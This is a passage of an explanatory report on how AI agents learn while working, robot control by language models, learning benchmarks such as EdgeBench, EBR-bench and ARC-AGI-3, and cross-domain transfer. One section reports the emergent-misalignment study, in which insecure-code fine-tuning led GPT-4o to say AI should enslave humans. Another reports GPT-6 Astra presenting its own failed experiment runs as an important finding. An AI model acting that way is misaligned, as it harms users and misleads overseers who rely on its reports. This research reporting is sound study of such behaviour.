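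With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the language model, the system succeeded in 83.4% of attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The best trained policy, which learned from 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 61.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from scenes with altered textures, lighting, table heights and clutter, where the system scored 83.2% and the trained policy 41.8%. In plain scenes, the system scored 83.6% and the trained policy 81.5%. The trained policies had seen only plain scenes, and Fang and colleagues left out policies trained on altered ones, so the comparison measures robustness to unfamiliar settings more than skill at the tasks.

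To find out what the demonstration contributed, they compared four versions on ten of the tasks:

| What the system had | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 68.0 |
| Instruction, with the demonstration in the prompt | 67.5 |
| Notes written from the demonstration, without practice | 69.0 |
| Notes from the demonstration, revised through practice | 78.5 |

The demonstration alone made no measurable difference. Without it, the system could already succeed two thirds of the time using the instruction, its tools and the language model's pretraining. Practice without a demonstration didn't help either. In a separate set of runs, the success rate was 56.5% with practice alone and 86.0% with both. The full method scored 78.5% in one set of runs and 86.0% in another, after relearning its notes, so differences of a few points mean little.

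"One demonstration" is thus an accurate count of the recordings, but it leaves out much of what the system learned from: a simulator in which it could fail safely, a library of movements it had built beforehand with recordings from all 50 tasks, and a language model trained on a large part of the web. The notes also worked on a real robot of a different make. After an adjustment for its arms, the robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts at four simple tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls.

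### Language models in control of a body

General language models can now operate robots without demonstrations of the task. In the *HandsOn* tests, GPT-6 Astra had to set the position of every finger joint itself. It succeeded in 5.2% of Core-50 attempts and 1.9% of Transfer-16 attempts. The Transfer-16 rate is higher than any trained policy's, but it is based on three successes in 160 attempts. About 39% of all its attempts ended because it reached its limit on model calls, so a higher limit might have raised both scores.

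In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested nine language models in an easier setup, where the models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before it was tested in new rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 test attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The model earned full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt, and all nine models could steer around packages in a warehouse. But none of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

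The earlier GPT-6 Astra had similar strengths and weaknesses on RoboDojo, another simulated test. It briefly had the highest average score, ahead of specialised robot models, because it did very well on tasks such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it might not have ranked first if the test had included a couple more precision tasks. Broad knowledge from text evidently helps a model decide what a robot should do, but so far it has provided much less of the fine control that demonstrations teach.

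Part of that weakness comes from the control software. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with better software. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

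## Learning from experience while working

In Fang and colleagues' robot experiments, practice improved the system's notes while the language model's weights stayed fixed. Language models working on long computer tasks can improve in the same way. A model working this way, called an agent, takes an action, such as running a program. The harness adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses its next action based on everything in that context. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the input and affects the next prediction, just as an example in a prompt would.

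On a long job, the context fills up and the harness has to shorten it. In compaction, a summary of the earlier work replaces the full record, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. Suppose an agent finds in its first hour that a database accepts dates only with the year first. If the summary contains only "fixed date errors", the agent may use the wrong format again in the fifth hour.

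Agents can also save notes in files and reread them later. *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a 141-hour run of the game Minecraft in which the model's notes included "GREEN tall thing ahead was SUGARCANE, NOT creeper!" A creeper, a monster that explodes, had destroyed the model's best equipment, and afterwards the model did little but grow potatoes for several hours. Its notes helped it recognise creepers but evidently didn't include a plan for recovering from an attack.

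An agent can also store what it learns in the files it writes. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code while it played a maze game with guards. Astra first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for guards that move. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. By the end, much of its knowledge of the game was in the software it had written.

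### Telling learning from luck

Researchers often plot an agent's best score so far, which can never fall and tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. For example, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the best of two rolls averages about 4.5 and the best of six about 5.6. An agent that made random changes for 12 hours would also produce a rising curve. To show that an agent has learned something, researchers need to compare it with one that spends the same time on fresh starts.

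*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, makes this comparison using 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded human effort. An agent has at least 12 hours per task. It can test its work any number of times and submit it to a separate judge program, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. Five models attempted every task three times. Some runs lasted up to 72 hours, and all the runs together took about 38,000 hours.

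Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 of the tasks both for 12 hours without a break and in six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted between attempts and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the restarts averaged 36.1. Luck over repeated tries therefore can't explain the whole result.

The 6.9-point difference isn't purely due to learning, though, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its notes and the judge's feedback. An agent that had to restart its work every two hours could score lower even if it remembered everything it had learned.

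A second experiment changed only how much the model could keep in its context. With room for a million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher across 42 tasks after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. It could save files in both cases, so files and summaries evidently don't fully replace the original record.

### The shape of the curve

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score rose quickly and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues fitted this formula to it:

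$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

*S*(*t*) is the average best score after *t* hours, and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling it approaches. The score reaches half of that ceiling at time $t_{\text{mid}}$, and *β* sets how steeply it rises around then. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and *β* = 1, the score is 20 after half an hour, 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 50 after five and 55 after eleven. Gains slow over time, with only 15 points added in the nine hours after the first two. With *β* = 2, the rise around the midpoint is steeper, from 12 after half an hour to 48 after two hours.

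The formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average curves, but a close fit is unsurprising, because an average of hundreds of scores that can't fall will be smooth whatever produces them. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. A formula in which every doubling of the time adds the same number of points did clearly worse, with a typical error of 0.72. The data therefore show that progress levels off, but they hardly favour this formula over the other S-shaped ones. The formula is more useful for forecasting. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour curve with a typical error below one point.

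They also offer an explanation. Suppose a task's score consists of many small units, such as tests passed, and each unit the agent has solved makes related ones easier. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that it has reached, then

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be solved. At *x* = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.25*β*, and at 0.1 or 0.9 it is only 0.09*β*. Solving this equation gives the fitted formula. The derivation assumes that solved units help about equally with all unsolved ones and that each step up in difficulty multiplies the work. Because the rival curves fit so well, the data offer little support for these assumptions.

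Single runs look much rougher than the average. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to recreate the analysis from the first published detection of gravitational waves. It raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, but only 27 of them improved that score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, and the weakest part was about the speed and separation of the two black holes. GPT-5.5 concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour, with 17 submissions. This is better evidence of learning than the rising total, because an agent making random changes would have no reason to concentrate on the weakest part.

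### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that newer models learn faster, and that learning speed doubles about every three months. A model with more knowledge gets higher scores without learning anything, so they chose 18 tasks on which models had similar scores at the first attempt, averaging 6.9 points. They defined learning speed as the number of points a model gained in two hours. That gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

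Eightfold growth is three doublings, or one every 74 days. The three-month estimate comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date. Neither rate can last on this measure, because the maximum score is 100, which limits the gain to about 93 points.

Comparing learners whose first attempts scored the same controls for less of the difference in prior knowledge than it appears to. Suppose two programmers each hand in a rough version after ten minutes, and both get 7 points. Two hours later, one has 40 points and the other has 12. The higher scorer may have learned more from the feedback, or may already have been the better programmer and needed time to use skills that a rough draft doesn't show.

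The researchers also checked whether newer models simply try more often. The newer GPT models submitted more work, but models from other companies didn't, and later models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The number of attempts therefore can't be the full explanation, but general ability still could be, since more of a good programmer's changes will work whether or not she is learning. The two-hour time limit also favours models that generate text faster.

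The published comparison between continuous runs and restarts covers only Opus 4.8. Repeating it for each generation of models would be a stronger test. If newer models gained more from a continuous run than older ones did, that would suggest they use experience better. The eightfold rise is therefore good evidence that agents get more done in two hours on tasks they initially do badly on, but weaker evidence that they learn faster.

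### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether an agent improves with practice by having it replay the same game from the start. The game is Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The benchmark uses the game's first five days and counts 21 objectives toward the score. An experienced person takes two to four hours per playthrough. The agent has the rules and a card database and can write notes between playthroughs, but it must work out which objectives count.

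When Epoch AI introduced the test in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well after 30 playthroughs as at the start. They still scored far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives. Newer models outscored those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

The models' main weakness was tactical. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round and could play about 15 rounds a day, while a player making random moves lost 3.5 cards per round and could play about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, so they could play fewer than eight rounds a day, and they didn't get better at avoiding damage. The models also explored too little. Players choose their own deck, and there are 32 basic types, but each model's most-used type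 made up at least half of its practice games and sometimes all of them.

Epoch AI also gave the models an experienced player's advice, which helped them complete 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models could therefore use good advice to some extent, but didn't manage to write it themselves.

The early results came from only one to three runs per model. Later that month, Epoch AI increased this to at least ten and introduced a direct measure of learning. The agent plays ten times, knowing that only the last two playthroughs count. In a separate run, it plays just twice and has to do as well as it can from the start. With *s* for the scores in the long run and *r* for those in the short one, the learning gain is

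$$G = \max(s_9, s_{10}) - \max(r_1, r_2)$$

If an agent completes 9 and 11 objectives in two games at the end of the long run, and 6 and 8 in the short one, its gain is the difference between the better scores, 11 − 8 = 3. An agent that completes 15 in every one of these games has a gain of zero, although it plays much better. Because both scores are the better of two, neither benefits more from lucky games.

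The measured gain is still noisy. Epoch AI has cut the runs per setting from ten to five to make room for more experiments. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two objectives, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3, so a measured gain of two objectives would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### What the audit and the human players added

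Epoch AI hired an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit EBR-bench. The auditors praised the game as a test but were less satisfied with it as a test of learning. They said it weakened itself by "under-eliciting", meaning that a different set-up might bring out more learning. They found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, and they suggested making the agents reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It accepts that models can probably learn more than EBR-bench shows.

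The auditors' concern had some basis. Epoch AI compared starting compaction at 250,000 tokens with starting it near the model's limit. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a difference of almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. A technical setting can thus change the score by about as much as most of the learning gains that Epoch AI later measured, and in opposite directions for different models. More context isn't always better. Even Opus 4.8 did slightly better in this game with earlier compaction, which is surprising given its *EdgeBench* result.

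At first, the human standard was based on one experienced player. Epoch AI then ran a trial from mid-July to mid-August. It recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' networks, paid them $30 an hour and offered bonuses for high scores. They used a text interface built on the same game engine and had up to ten playthroughs and 60 hours. Two dropped out. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

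People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their last two playthroughs with their first two. This may overstate how much they learned, since they knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, but the transcripts suggest that they tried hard in those anyway.

In September, according to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card that let it bypass much of the travel and damage that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how powerful it was, but the best human player had used the same approach. Epoch AI considers the approach legitimate but banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game. The ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models it checked.

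Astra's perfect scores show that it found something earlier models had missed, but it may not have needed practice to find it. A model that recognised the card's power while reading the card database could also complete all 21 objectives in the short run, and would then have a learning gain of zero.

The clearest evidence of learning came in October. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. At the time of the audit, gains had been either negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI also found that more capable models wrote better notes. It had tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice added little.

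### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 allows much less time for learning. The agent has to infer even the goal of each game (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). It receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no explanation of what the cells represent (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It might press a key, see a block move and infer that it controls the block.

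ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find the median number of actions people take to complete each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the human median. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its median, which probably makes the standard harder to beat.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

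In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer supplies. For Astra, it also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Without that reasoning, a model may have a note that a red switch opens a door but no record of the three other explanations it has ruled out.

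This matters more than how long the model thinks. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Having to rediscover things evidently lowers the score and also raises the cost. The 99.9% run in the adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost $26,000.

OpenAI had demonstrated the effect before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. The technology news site The Decoder explains that the official harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fair.

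Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% with no change to its weights. They replayed any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, so a little of the gain may come from luck on the second try, but most of it must come from the harness.

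ARC Prize's adapter score shows how well a system can learn in the form that a customer might use, while its standard harness score also tests whether the model can decide what is worth writing down. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The site had itself compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The increase within the standard harness, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in under two months, is still very large.

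The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives those for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

Fable leads when the model has only its own notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra does when the harness keeps everything. GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score in an adapter run that cost $4,100, less than a quarter of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's best run.

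### Fewer actions than people

In the adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games. Models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people do.

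By this measure, Astra learns new games faster than people. But the measure leaves out the computing between actions and what the model had learned beforehand. The scored games were hidden from developers, but public examples of the genre had been available since March. When Opus 5 made its jump in July, The Decoder considered targeted training a plausible cause and reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains. A model trained on hundreds of similar games may need only a few actions to identify a new game's type.

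The ability was also far from universal in October. ARC Prize's *Results* list Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, a month after the first Astra. So an efficient harness alone isn't enough, and the claim that "AI learns new games faster than people" is true only of the strongest models.

Astra's notes help explain its efficiency. It used them to record positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up during play, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to two coloured mechanisms. Such a model of the game lets the agent plan several moves without trying them first, whether or not it amounts to understanding.

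### One model, three results

GPT-5.5 took all three tests. On *EdgeBench*, it gained about eight times as many points in two hours as a model released seven months earlier. But it didn't improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, and it scored less than 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. These results are compatible because the tests require an agent to do different things.

*EdgeBench* makes it easy to keep an improvement. The judge reports each submission's score, the files stay in place, and the best score counts even if everything after it fails. GPT-5.5 could make nearly 200 submissions that barely helped or made things worse and still finish with a much better analysis. Many of the tasks also involve programming and mathematics, areas in which developers train their models heavily.

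In Earthborne Rangers, an agent keeps an improvement after the game ends only if it has written down what caused it. The notes have to contain a strategy that still works when the cards come out in a different order. It is also hard to know what to write, because luck can make a good decision fail or a poor one succeed. A model compacts its context several times in a single playthrough, and it can lose the lesson each time.

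The ARC-AGI-3 games have no such randomness, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and one well-chosen experiment can reveal a rule. This suits a model that reasons well and remembers its reasoning, which may be why scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months, while practice in the board game still added a few objectives out of 21. ARC Prize warns that its games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

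The scores also treat starting ability differently. EBR-bench subtracts it, *EdgeBench* tries to match it across models, and ARC-AGI-3 leaves it in. An agent that guesses the rules of a game at first sight would get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, but an agent that plays Earthborne Rangers perfectly from the start would have a learning gain of zero.

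## Transfer from one domain to another

A model can acquire a wide range of abilities without any of them helping another. GPT-5.5, which made fast progress on *EdgeBench* but none at Earthborne Rangers, could also draft a contract or explain a chemical reaction. People who say that AI carries knowledge across domains often have this range of abilities in mind.

### Three meanings of breadth

"Breadth" sometimes describes the training data. A model trained on law reports, chemistry textbooks and chess games has broad data, and a model pretrained on much of the web clearly does too. Looking at the data is enough to check for this kind of breadth.

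A model's gains can also be called broad when its abilities rise together, as when a company's new model beats the old one at law, chemistry and chess. Benchmark scores can show such gains but don't reveal the cause, because the company may have added training data in every field.

Transfer is a claim about cause and effect. If two models receive the same training, except that one also trains on domain *A*, the transfer from *A* to *B* is the difference in their scores on *B*:

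$$T_{A\to B} = s_B(\text{with }A) - s_B(\text{without }A)$$

If a model scores 60 in chemistry after extra training in chess, and an otherwise identical model without that training scores 58, the transfer is two points. Transfer can also be negative, when training on chess makes the model worse at chemistry. Training a frontier model twice is very expensive, so most of the evidence on transfer comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

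### What benchmark scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it. Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and a general factor fitted the scores. The simplest model of this kind is

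$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j\,g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of model *i* on test *j*, measured in standard deviations from the average. $g_i$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part of the score that general ability doesn't explain. If $\lambda_j$ is 0.9, general ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in scores on that test.

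Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar result with a related method. A single dimension captured about 80% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks, and three captured about 97%.

However, scores can have a common factor without any transfer. A hypothetical model could have three sealed compartments, for law, chemistry and chess. If each new version had more data and parameters in every compartment, its scores in all three fields might rise from 40 to 50 to 60. Factor analysis would then find one factor that explains all the variation in the scores, although nothing passed between the compartments. Real models also differ greatly in size and training data, and Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor.

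The factor also leaves out differences that matter to users, especially among the best models, which are all large and well trained. The ECI puts overall ability on one scale, but Epoch AI also calculates versions for individual fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

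### Ability profiles

A study led by the University of Cambridge and published in Nature in April 2026 starts from what each question requires instead of from correlations between scores. Its preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), defined 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete.

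Each demand has a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit, with a written description of every level up to "5 or above". A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For every demand, its ratings on a sample of questions correlated at 0.75 or higher with levels agreed by five people.

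The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure one ability, they used only questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, and plotted each model's success rate at each level of demand. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that measurement. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

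This is an advantage over factor analysis, whose factors depend on which models are in the sample. Zhou and colleagues point out that two such analyses, only months apart, found different factors.

To predict success on new questions, the researchers trained a small program for each model. It takes a question's 18 levels and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer, and returns a probability that the model will succeed. Given two random questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the higher probability to the one the model got right 84% of the time when it had trained on questions from the same tasks. This fell to 81% for tasks withheld from its training and 75% for whole benchmarks withheld. Random guessing would get 50%.

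A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions also scored 84% on familiar tasks, but it did worse than the small program on withheld ones. The demand levels therefore capture something that different tasks share. The small program's probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on withheld benchmarks. But it puts a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, so it can't reliably predict whether a model will get a particular question right.

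The models' abilities improved unevenly. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, were much better at logic and quantity, and also at questions about other people's beliefs. That last result looks like transfer from mathematics and programming to social understanding, but it is based on only about 300 questions, and the models differed in more than their reasoning training.

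Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks measure abilities that their designers didn't intend to test. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable skill in several other areas. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "science" may therefore require the same knowledge, so their scores can rise together.

AI can reason, "but only to a point", according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Researchers had disagreed about whether AI can reason because their tests demanded different levels of the same abilities. A model with a reasoning ability of 4 will pass most questions at level 2 and fail most at level 6, so one team reports that it reasons and another that it doesn't. The most capable model in the study's preprint was o1, which is about two years old, so its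 limits are not those of current models, but the explanation for the disagreement doesn't depend on where those limits are.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

Neither common factors nor profiles reveal where an ability came from. Experiments that change the training data can.

Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models with and without computer code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54. Performance on code improved far more, rising twelvefold.

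Petty and colleagues, also in 2024, varied the share of code in the training data and found both gains and losses. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a structured output, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world. When the amount of training is fixed, adding code means training on less of other kinds of data.

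Results for mathematics are also mixed. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on maths improved performance on other reasoning tasks, though partly by teaching the model the answer format. Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that improved strongly in maths did not improve similarly elsewhere. Because different developers had trained these models in different ways, the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on maths alone. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other fields, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations often damaged the model's general abilities.

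How far training carries over to other domains seems to depend on what the model already knew. Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning in six domains and tested how training in each affected performance in the others. Models got better at maths, programming and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on problems of the same kind. The researchers note that pretraining data contain plenty of maths, code and science and much less of the other three.

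This result suggests that practice in one field can bring out skills in another that the model already learned in pretraining. It fits the finding that the standard recipe for reinforcement learning mostly strengthens existing abilities. If the model didn't learn those skills in pretraining, practice in a different field will do little to improve them.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found an extreme case of generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code without mentioning that it contains a security hole. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

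The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen before the test, the rate was about 6%. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users don't want.

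To test whether bad code alone damages a model, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the first copy had evidently generalized from the implied intention to harm the user. Turner and colleagues later produced misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on sport, so the effect isn't limited to programming.

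Emergent misalignment shows that training in one narrow field can change a model's behaviour in fields with no obvious connection to it, so a language model can't consist of sealed compartments like those in the earlier example. But the training spread a tendency rather than a skill. GPT-4o had already learned from pretraining how villains talk, and the 6,000 examples of insecure code made it more likely to talk that way. Nobody would expect those examples to teach it medicine. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that behaviour generalises broadly, but much weaker evidence that competence does.

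### Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

When a model passes a test that differs from its training data, it is natural to conclude that it will also do well on other unfamiliar tests.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied programs that classify pictures, including satellite images and photographs of wild animals. The programs that were more accurate on pictures like their training data were also more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This relationship was strong across different designs and amounts of training, but weaker in some cases, such as images of tissue samples.

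But this could just mean that better models do better on everything. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed that effect in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether "An animal is outdoors" follows from "A dog is running in the park". Eight public datasets test this skill in different ways. The researchers trained the models on at most 128 examples from one dataset and tested them repeatedly during training on that dataset and the other seven.

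For each unfamiliar dataset *d*, they estimated the score to expect from the model's score on the familiar one, and recorded how far the actual score was above or below it:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{familiar}})$$

Here *t* is a point during training and $f^{d}$ is the fitted prediction. Suppose a model that scores 80% on the familiar dataset usually scores 60% on dataset A and 55% on dataset B. If it scores 66% and 58% at point *t*, its surpluses are 6 and 3 points. When surpluses on A tend to come with surpluses on B, the score on A helps predict the score on B beyond what the score on the familiar dataset predicts.

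The researchers found no consistent pattern. The surpluses on two datasets could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent. Overall scores were also uneven. After training on the dataset SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on the dataset MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS but 60.7% on a set of science questions, where OPT scored 76.8%.

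The results cover one kind of task and models far weaker than today's. They don't contradict Miller and colleagues, because a better model can still be better on average, but they mean that a single unfamiliar test is poor evidence of general ability. An earlier paper, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), gave a similar warning about indirect signs that a model will cope with new data. One such sign is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy across several domains. It worked only for some tasks, though it had seemed to work generally.

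### Epoch AI's own jobs

Office work combines many skills in ways that no benchmark has prepared a model for. Epoch AI tested how models handle such work with 11 tasks from its staff's own jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same standards as employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

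The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work. Astra, for instance, ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

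*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six newer models did on the test in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to notice what needs fixing.

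The 17-point gap illustrates what a common factor can miss, since two models with the same overall ability on benchmarks differed greatly on work unlike the benchmarks. Some caution is needed because the tasks are few and come from a single organisation. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first try, so "none" partly reflects which tasks were left.

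In the October test, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a house style from examples. Developers can also check answers most easily in coding, which makes it easier to use reinforcement learning there. If coding skill transferred strongly to judgement, the difference should be smaller. But judgement may be harder, or people may grade it more strictly.

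Models fail the employee standard, but they are improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI matches a paid professional's work on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects to that standard than their predecessors. These gains show abilities rising together, which could result from transfer or from more training in each field.

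### Transfer or broad training?

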